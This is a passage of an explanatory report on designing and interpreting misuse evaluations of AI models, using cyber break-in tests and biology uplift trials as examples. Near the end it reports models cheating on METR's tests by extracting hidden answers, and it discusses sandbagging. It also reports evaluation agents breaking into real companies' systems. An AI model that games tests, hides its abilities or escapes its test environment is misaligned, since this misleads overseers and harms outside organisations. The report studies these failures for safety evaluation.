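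### Which sixteen cases to run

Running each of the 1,024 combinations ten times would take 10,240 attempts. Pairwise testing needs far fewer. The table contains 160 possible pairs of values, and each case includes ten of them, so covering every pair takes at least 16 cases. The grid below shows that 16 are enough. Each row is a level of operator skill and each column a compute budget. The three digits in a cell give the network size, the defences and the tools.

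| | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skill 1** | 1-1-1 | 2-2-2 | 3-3-3 | 4-4-4 |
| **Skill 2** | 4-2-3 | 3-1-4 | 2-4-1 | 1-3-2 |
| **Skill 3** | 2-3-4 | 1-4-3 | 4-1-2 | 3-2-1 |
| **Skill 4** | 3-4-2 | 4-3-1 | 1-2-4 | 2-1-3 |

The concrete scenario above is the cell for skill 3 and budget 3. Every pair of values from two different parameters occurs exactly once in the grid.

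A pairwise set need not cover every combination of three values. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues show in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* that it covers at least 1/v of these combinations when every parameter has v values. In this grid it covers exactly a quarter, or 160 of 640. A well-chosen set of 64 cases could cover all 640.

*TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, explains that combinatorial testing assumes most failures depend on only a few conditions. That assumption is more plausible for software faults than for break-ins, which may need a capable team, a large budget, weak defences and good tools all at once. The grid has no case that combines the values of all four most favourable to the attacker. The evaluators could add it by swapping tool settings 3 and 4 throughout the grid, without losing any pairs, but they would first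 have to notice that it was missing.

Coverage alone is therefore a poor measure of a test set. *M³-Test* (2026) applies covering arrays, the general form of such grids, to models that answer questions about images. It also runs the complete set of tests, so it can judge each reduced set by the failures that set exposes. Misuse evaluators can rarely run a complete set for comparison.

Kuhn and colleagues also describe base-choice testing, in which testers start from one case and change a single value at a time. With five parameters of four values, this again takes 16 cases. They cover only 70 of the 160 pairs, but if the evaluators start from the case that most favours the attacker, every other case differs from it by only one value. Kuhn and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 faults planted in five programs, in which base-choice testing found as many faults as two combinatorial methods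 that needed more tests. For a misuse threat, base-choice testing is probably the better use of the first 16 cases.

Some parameters have no obvious value for the starting case. A larger network may contain more weak computers, but the records may also be harder to find. Base-choice testing already covers this because it includes all four network sizes, with the other values held at their most favourable.

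Constraints between parameters complicate the choice of cases. Suppose the evaluators decide that firms with 50 or 100 computers never have staff on call. That rules out 128 combinations, including two cases in the grid. Each of those two cases also contained nine permitted pairs. The evaluators can restore these pairs by replacing each case with two new ones, which brings the grid to 18 cases. Kuhn and colleagues built a program that flags tests that break such constraints. The program cannot check whether a constraint is true, and this one may not be, since a small firm might well pay an outside company to watch its network.

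### Ten failures in a row

Suppose ten teams try the same case and all fail. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5% when p is 26%. The evaluators can therefore claim with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below 26%. At a rate of 26%, a group that could try ten times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so the ten failures don't rule out an attack that nearly always works for a persistent group.

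The evaluators would need 59 failures in a row to bring the bound down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. These figures also assume independent attempts, so the evaluators have to restore the network after each one.

With a fixed number of attempts, evaluators have to choose between testing more cases and repeating each case more often. With 1,024 attempts, they could run every combination once. If every attempt failed, the average success rate would be below 0.3%, but the success rate in any single case could still be as high as 95%. They could instead run the 16 cases in the grid 64 times each. If every attempt failed, the success rate in each of those cases would be below 4.6%, but the evaluators would have no direct evidence about the other 1,008 cases.

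### When success is the dangerous result

The good result in a driving test is usually something the vehicle does, such as braking in time, whereas in a misuse test it is a failed attack. But an attack can also fail because the evaluators used the model badly. Running the test 299 times doesn't fix this if every attempt uses the same poor supporting software. In the buffer-overflow tests of GPT-4 Turbo, better supporting software accounted for most of the improvement.

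Barnett and Thiergart therefore treat a success as a lower bound on a model's abilities and hold that a failure sets no upper bound. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, express the same reasoning as a statistical model. They place all dangers on a single scale and use the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. If the AI system's true level is yₜ and r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u, the probability that the estimate is no higher than ŷ is

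$$F(\hat{y})=\exp\left(-\int_{\hat{y}}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

For example, suppose the true level is 6 and the sensitivity is 0.5 at every level. The probability that the tests detect nothing above level 4 is then e⁻¹, or 37%. Doubling the sensitivity between levels 4 and 6 reduces this probability to 14%. Adding a hundred easy tests below level 4 would not change the probability, although it could change an average score considerably. Bova and colleagues assume that a system always fails tests for dangers beyond its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

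The single scale is the weak point. One model might help a team defeat weak defences on a network of 400 computers, while another might help it defeat strong defences on a network of 50. It isn't clear which model is more dangerous, and there is no rule among the five parameters for deciding.

Weak elicitation is a smaller problem for this threat than for many others. Evaluators only need to elicit the capabilities that attackers could, and Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs. Evaluators may also have a version of the model without safety training, or permission to retrain it for the task. Attackers have neither as long as the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, stay secret. If the weights are public, attackers can retrain the model too. A state may also have experts whom no evaluator can match.

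But amateurs can use tools that experts have written. If someone publishes better supporting software six months after the model's release, the group can download it. The evaluators should therefore test with tools better than any the group has today. They can do this and still respect the constraint on expert help if they allow only tools that an unskilled group could plausibly obtain and run. Carmakers have less of this problem because they largely control changes to the driving software.

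Evaluators can also check that the test can detect success. Speh and colleagues recommended trying a scenario on a system known to have the fault. Here, that would mean having a security professional attack the same network with the same tools. If the professional also fails, the network may be impossible to break into within 30 days, and the teams' failure is no evidence about the model. If the professional succeeds within a day, while the teams keep failing even as the evaluators improve the tools, the teams' failure is fairly good evidence that the model gives them too little help, though it doesn't prove that no better tool exists.

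### The attacker's choice of case

Attackers look for the firm and the tools that give them the best chance, whereas drivers do not choose the cut-in that an automated vehicle handles worst. Suppose the teams always fail in 15 of the 16 cases in the grid and succeed 40% of the time in the other. The average success rate across the grid is 2.5%, but a group that knows which case works and can try it five times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

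Weighting the cases by how common they are among firms makes the average even more misleading. If only one firm in 1,000 matches the vulnerable case, that case gets a tiny weight, but the group needs only one such firm. Importance sampling does not solve this, because its correction relies on fixed frequencies, while attackers switch to whatever works.

However, a group cannot choose everything. It can choose a target and tools, but it cannot become skilled at will, and it may not be able to see how well a firm is defended. The total harm also depends on how many groups try. The following sum combines the attackers' choice with their numbers:

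$$H=D\sum_{s} N_s\,\max_{c}\,p(s,c)$$

Here Nₛ is the number of attempts each year by groups of skill level s, p(s, c) is their success rate in case c, and D is the average damage from a successful attack. The maximum covers only cases that such a group could choose. Suppose groups that only use office software make 1,000 attempts a year and succeed 1% of the time in their best case, which gives 10 successful attacks. Groups that manage computers at work make only 50 attempts but succeed 30% of the time, which gives 15.

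This sum overstates the harm because real groups do not always find their best case, while an average over all firms understates it because attackers search for easy targets. The gap between the two figures shows how much the harm depends on what attackers know. If the gap is large, developers and firms have good reason to keep the vulnerable combination secret until someone fixes it.

Frequency thus matters for the number and skill of the attackers, while the easiest case matters for their targets and methods. The easiest case is enough to decide whether one group could cause a disaster, but estimating losses from ordinary crime also requires knowing how many attackers there are.

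### Values with no distance between them

A vehicle that handles curves with radii of 600 and 700 metres will probably handle one of 650 metres. Evaluators can't infer results this way between "regular updates" and "automatic alerts", because there is no midpoint between them. A search program that improves its cases step by step has a similar problem, because it has no measure of how close one set of defences is to another.

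Pairwise and base-choice testing avoid this difficulty because they treat values as labels. Evaluators can also replace some categories with measurements. Instead of "staff on call", they could record how many minutes pass before someone reads an alert. They might then find that the attack succeeds once the delay exceeds 40 minutes, which would give firms a response time to aim for.

Operator skill is harder to measure. Two teams with the same score on a computing test may know quite different things. The order of the four levels is still useful. If teams that can only use office software succeed more often than teams that manage computers at work, the evaluators should suspect a mistake in the test or an unusual weakness in the model's help for skilled users. They should not assume that intermediate skill levels will produce intermediate results.

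### Frequency data from usage logs

Attackers avoid being recorded, and victims may never notice an attack or may not report it. The values in the table above are therefore guesses, and there is no equivalent of the PEGASUS recordings to correct them with.

Companies that offer models over the internet have part of the missing information in their usage logs, which can show what people asked for, which tools they connected, how much computing time they paid for and how often they retried after a refusal. Google DeepMind's collection of attempted AI cyberattacks shows that a provider can analyse misuse on a large scale. A provider could use its logs to set realistic ranges for budgets and numbers of attempts, and publish the ranges without revealing anyone's conversations.

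The logs usually do not show how well the target was defended or whether the attack worked. They also leave out people who run a model on their own computers. They cover the use of existing models, while a pre-release evaluation concerns a new one. If the new model makes break-ins easier, more groups may attempt them, just as drivers cut in more often in front of a vehicle that leaves a larger gap.

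Some decisions need only rough frequencies. In the sum above, a tenfold error in the number of attackers causes a tenfold error in the estimated harm. But a developer who compares a new model with the previous one can use the same figure for both, so the error cancels unless the new model attracts more attackers. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the attack is possible needs no frequencies.

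### An operational design domain for general-purpose AI

Testers of a motorway pilot can leave out city junctions because its operational design domain is limited to motorways, but general-purpose models have no comparable limit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) warn in *What's Your Context* that such models can exceed the context-specific bounds of established methods for showing that a system is safe.

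*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), published by the security company Trail of Bits, proposes giving general-purpose AI an operational design domain too. Khlaaf argues that without one, general-purpose AI has too many possible applications for its risks to be evaluated. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design under specific requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle for every purpose.

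The proposed domain has five categories:

- the application, such as health care or finance
- the people involved, including users, the people whose data the model processes, and anyone who checks its output
- the vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as its training data or user interface
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race
- assets, including data, money and computing resources

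Developers may add categories. They then assess the risks of each intended use separately. The assessors have to consider every category, even if it looks harmless, list the hazards and rate each hazard by its probability and severity. Khlaaf doesn't say how to estimate the probabilities, which is a considerable gap because nobody can derive a trained model's behaviour from its design.

The proposal works best for a specific product. Suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers' questions. The operational design domain could specify retail as the application, customers as the users, a chat window as the interface and order records as the data. An assessor could then ask whether a customer can see someone else's order, or whether the model gives worse answers to people who write in a second language. Both are much easier to test than whether the model is safe in general.

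The obvious objection is that a group planning a break-in will ignore the domain, and the harm then occurs because the model also works well outside it. The problem doesn't arise in ISO 34502, which excludes misuse altogether, and Khlaaf's list of roles contains no attacker.

Khlaaf gives part of an answer by distinguishing safety, which protects the world from the system, from security, which protects the system from hostile people. Threat modelling comes from security, so Khlaaf considers it unsuitable on its own for measuring the harm a system does to others, but allows it as one part of a wider safety assessment. The break-in requires both because the group uses the model to attack a firm, rather than attacking the model itself. A safety assessment would cover the harm to the firm, and a threat model would cover the people who choose the target and keep trying.

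An operational design domain can also limit use if the provider can enforce it. A carmaker can prevent a motorway pilot from switching on when its map shows a city street. An AI provider can limit who has an account, which tools the model may use and how much computing time a customer can buy. OpenAI set such a boundary when it decided to release GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers. But a user's purpose is harder to detect than a car's location, because an employee testing their firm's defences may type the same requests as an attacker. The provider cannot enforce any boundary on a model once its weights are public.

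Evaluators would therefore need separate descriptions of intended use and misuse. The developer can set the limits of intended use, but the ranges for misuse must reflect what attackers can afford and obtain, as in the table of five parameters. Evaluators could then test the boundary by running the same cases with the provider's safeguards on and off. If the safeguards cut the success rate in the easiest case from 40% to 5%, they would stop most of the single attempts that would otherwise succeed. A group that could try 14 times would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, so the provider would also need to notice repeated attempts and close the account.

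## Experiments, trials and incidents that test the template on AI models

Nobody has run the break-in test from the previous section, but researchers have collected evidence on most of its assumptions, usually while studying something else. Much of this evidence dates from 2026, and newer models are more capable than some of those tested.

### What happens when the task changes slightly

Sixteen cases can represent 1,024 only if a result for one case also holds for similar cases. With a language model, a result may not hold even when the same case is run again. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models gave inconsistent answers to a repeated question at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. It also cites research in which slight changes of wording reversed a model's answer even in high-confidence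 settings.

Dobslaw and colleagues therefore treat any change to the prompt, the model or its settings as a new system under test. In the break-in example, the fixed values would include the exact instructions to the model as well as the three people and the 30 days.

Evaluators can also vary the wording on purpose, by writing a prompt template with blanks that software fills in. Dobslaw and colleagues compared three popular open-source tools that produce many test inputs from one description. Promptfoo and DeepEval use a language model to write inputs that differ in meaning, while Giskard changes the text by fixed rules. None of the three could combine repeated runs of the same input into one verdict. The tools also vary only the prompt text, so evaluators who want to vary the size of a network still have to build the networks.

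The budget is easier to study because evaluators can raise it in steps. In its basic cyber tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) covers six tasks that AISI expects to take a human expert more than eight hours each. Within the limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

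AISI keeps the token limit so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do. The limit is reasonable for measuring a trend, but a test of a misuse threat should use a limit that matches what the attacker can afford, because a failure at 2.5 million tokens is weak evidence about an attacker who can pay for 100 million.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

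As with driving scenarios, if 1,000 random prompts produce no dangerous answer, that only supports an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of dangerous answers, so a million prompts could still produce almost 3,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve the forecast by extracting more information from each prompt.

They measure a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly drawn answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses 9,999 times in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, although a single run would almost certainly show a refusal. Their method, which they call the Gumbel-tail method, works as follows:

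1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share S of all test prompts that scored at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, through the ten points. Statistical theory predicts such a line at the far end of one common family of distributions, the Gumbel family.
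4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, where n is the number of prompts expected after release, and convert the score back to a probability.

Solving the line for the score gives

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad p_n=e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, which does not follow from the line above it.)

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many prompts have divided the exponent by 1.5. On a straight line, every further factor of ten does the same:

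| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

One answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have revealed nothing. With the forecast, the developer can still estimate that someone who finds the best of 100,000 prompts would need only about 60 tries on average.

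Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. For each substance, a language model turned one short description into 100,000 prompts, so it also serves as an example of a tool for generating concrete cases. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual value.

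The Gumbel-tail forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, missed by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If these figures are for the same set of forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually useful but sometimes badly wrong. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

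In most of these tests, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. This method misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled at least 100 complete answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. The average error in this test was only a factor of about 1.5. One likely reason is that the smallest nonzero probability measurable from 100 to 500 answers is 1 in 500, which leaves less room for errors of several orders of magnitude.

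The overall risk can also be high when every single prompt has a low probability of eliciting a dangerous answer, if there are many prompts. If 100,000 prompts each had an elicitation probability of 1 in 50,000, the chance of at least one dangerous answer would be 86%. Jones and colleagues found high overall risk in their data even where no prompt worked reliably.

The forecasts assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues say that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. An attacker who rewrites a request after a refusal is no longer drawing from the distribution the developer tested. The method also depends on measuring very small probabilities without much computation. For a network attack that takes hours, evaluators cannot calculate the chance of success in a single pass. They would have to run the attack thousands of times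 to measure a chance of 1 in 1,000.

### Importance sampling inside small models

The earlier paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a model would pick a certain token as the next one across a known distribution of random texts. The true probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and Wu and Hilton checked the estimates against 4.3 billion random samples. They could run that many only because the models were tiny, with one to four layers.

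Two of their methods used importance sampling, as Zhao, Lam and colleagues had done for cut-ins. A program searched for texts that made the rare token more likely. Another method split the model's internal state for each text into two parts and recombined parts from different texts. This produces 4.3 billion combinations from 65,536 texts, but they are realistic only if the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling was generally more accurate.

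*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports problems with both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no text that made the model produce them, so it estimated a probability of zero. Recombining internal states tended to overestimate probabilities. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

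Parulekar and Liu instead divided the rare event into a series of more common ones. Their program keeps the internal states that come closest to producing the rare token, creates variations of them, and repeats this with a higher threshold. If one state in ten passes each of six thresholds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This method scored better than recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models when the researchers penalised overestimates and underestimates equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could score better because it tends to overestimate.

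Parulekar and Liu therefore suggest that people assessing catastrophic risks may prefer a method that overestimates. Developers can't use any of these methods for a release decision yet, because the 2026 experiments also used models with at most four layers, and because the methods need a known distribution of inputs. Nobody knows how attackers' inputs are distributed.

### From an undefended network to a hardened one

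Many cyber tests measure one skill at a time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) includes a larger proxy task, The Last Ones, in which a model must take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

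Chance can strongly affect a score from only ten attempts. With 3 successes in 10, the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and two equally good versions could easily score 3 and 6. A second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of improvement. No model had completed it before, and the later version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

Cooling Tower represents an attack on the computers that control industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers, so AISI warned that this failure did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial controls. When a model fails at one step in a long chain, evaluators don't learn how it would have done on the later steps. They can find out by starting some runs partway through the chain, provided they describe those runs as a separate, narrower scenario.

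The network in The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded from Mythos Preview's success only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. In terms of the break-in example, AISI tested only the weakest defence setting.

Within eight months, AISI had tested stronger defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on a simulated research company whose network has several layers of protection and no planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months building the simulation and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in.

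| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Route through the network | Planted, 32 steps | None planted |
| Defensive software | None | Automatic protection on the computers |
| Security staff | None | None |
| Results | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, later version 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. This implies, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under these conditions. The result is much firmer than the one on The Last Ones, although the number of runs is similar.

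Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for a run by GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both costs are well within the $10 to $10,000 range of budgets in the break-in example. At GPT-6.2 Astra's average cost per token, the 2.5 million tokens allowed in AISI's basic tests would cost about $6, less than the smallest of those budgets.

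But an error in the range's router changed the scenario AISI had designed. The models could reach internal services without first breaking into computers on the edge of the network, though they still had no passwords. These runs were not a refinement of the intended scenario, because they started partly inside the network and the attacker was meant to start outside. According to Mathur, AISI will test both starting positions in the next version, which will make the starting position a parameter with two values.

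AISI also switched off the models' safeguards and one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. Help Net Security reports that the network was small and lacked the real users, old systems and cloud services that most organisations have. Old systems and careless users would probably make a real network easier to attack, but a security team would make it harder. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

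Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly said that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The test does not establish the article's own claim that the Astra models are far better than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, because AISI had not yet tried other companies' models on Zero Energy. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more direct because AISI tested both generations on the same network.

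Evaluators can make tests more realistic by using real software. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) gives models a security goal against current commercial products without planting a flaw, so any weakness a model finds also exists outside the test. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on easy tasks rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 15% to 30% at the next difficulty level.

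AISI tested several models on a staging copy of its own research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. Over two weeks, its staff and the models found several real faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is evidence that the models' skills carry over to real systems. Because the staff were working with the models to repair the system, it does not show that an outsider could have found and used the same fault unnoticed.

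None of these tests counts actual victims, and benchmark scores cannot replace such a count. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) described sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. Similar scores could mean both models were less dangerous than Anthropic claimed, or that GPT-5.5 was more dangerous than people had noticed.

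### Novices in a biology laboratory

The network ranges measure what a model can do alone. When volunteers do the work with a model's help, the result also depends on whether they ask the right questions and can follow the answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by Hong and colleagues, reports what they call the largest public randomised trial of such help in dual-use synthetic biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. Among the 153 novices, 5.2% of those with language models completed the laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without.

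These percentages match 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. Uplift, measured as Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio, is therefore 0.79, which would mean the models made the novices slightly less successful. But with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the trial cannot rule out that the models nearly tripled the success rate. The models would have had to raise the rate from 6.6% to about 22% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect.

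An easier outcome would have made the trial more sensitive. If half of the unaided novices had reached some earlier step, a trial of the same size could have detected a rise to about 72%, only a 1.4-fold uplift. However, an earlier step is further from the harm in the threat model, so evaluators would need evidence that people who reach it are more likely to finish.

The trial was better designed than most misuse evaluations. Hong and colleagues registered the design in advance, had independent judges assess the results, and fixed the statistical analysis before anyone knew which group was which, so they could not have picked a favourable outcome afterwards.

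There was reason to doubt that benchmark scores would carry over to the laboratory. Leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of developing and troubleshooting protocols, but such tests leave out manual skill and the practical knowledge that people gain only by doing the work. They also don't show whether a novice can get expert advice out of a model over a long task. The trial used models from mid-2025, and no one appears to have published a similar one with models from 2026. The result is still a useful warning about proxy tasks, but it is weak evidence about current models.

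### How the scoring rule changes the result

In June 2026, the research organisation METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR expresses length as the time a skilled person would need. The test consisted of over 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026) detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way, and published three results:

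| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Removed from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Removing such attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

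METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Evaluators should not automatically apply METR's usual rule in a misuse evaluation, because someone who uses a model to steal customer records does not care whether it follows the rules of a test. If the model gets past the access controls on a file, it has shown an ability useful to an attacker, but if it reads the answer from a file the evaluators forgot to delete, it may have shown little. Evaluators need to decide before the test which shortcuts an attacker could also use on a real target, and record the others separately.

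METR believes the prompts and exact task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Two evaluators using the same tasks and scoring rule could then report different time horizons because one stated the rules more clearly.

Evaluators face a similar problem when they combine several runs into one verdict. Dobslaw and colleagues suggest that a strict requirement should pass only if no run violates it, while a softer one could pass if most runs meet it. Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, which would count as failure under a majority rule but as proof of capability under a rule that requires only one success. The one-success rule is appropriate for a misuse threat in which the attacker can try again.

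Developers also need to decide what success rate is worrying. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes rating a model by the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a chosen threshold, such as 10%. With that threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra would both reach at least the second level of Irregular's tasks on commercial products. With a threshold of 50%, GPT-6 Astra would reach only the easy level and GPT-5.6 Sol none. Under this method, success should also decline as tasks get harder, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better at the second level than at the easy one. The difference of one percentage point may well be chance, but the levels do reflect difficulty as the evaluators see it.

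### When the model notices the test or leaves it

A test result applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there as in the test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment, though this does not prove that it behaved differently as a result. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart warn that developers might then choose security measures that are too weak.

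If a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, training it on correct solutions may bring out the hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work for known security flaws but not for kinds of attack that no human has discovered, because nobody can supply examples of them. Sandbagging therefore weakens the evidence from failures but not from successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs on Zero Energy would show its ability even if it had detected that the network was simulated.

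When a test measures a model's behaviour rather than its ability, a good result can be harder to interpret than a bad one. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so obviously, because OpenAI and METR could detect it. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, it might be better behaved or better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR says that testers cannot distinguish these possibilities by examining a model just before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

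The test environment can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scorer worked. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported.

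These incidents are mainly a safety problem, but they also affect what a test measures. A model that can reach the internet may find help or answers that the evaluators did not include, and a second run may not reproduce the first. AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, so the router error changed only where the models started within the simulation. AISI plans to isolate the parts of the network more strictly in the next version.
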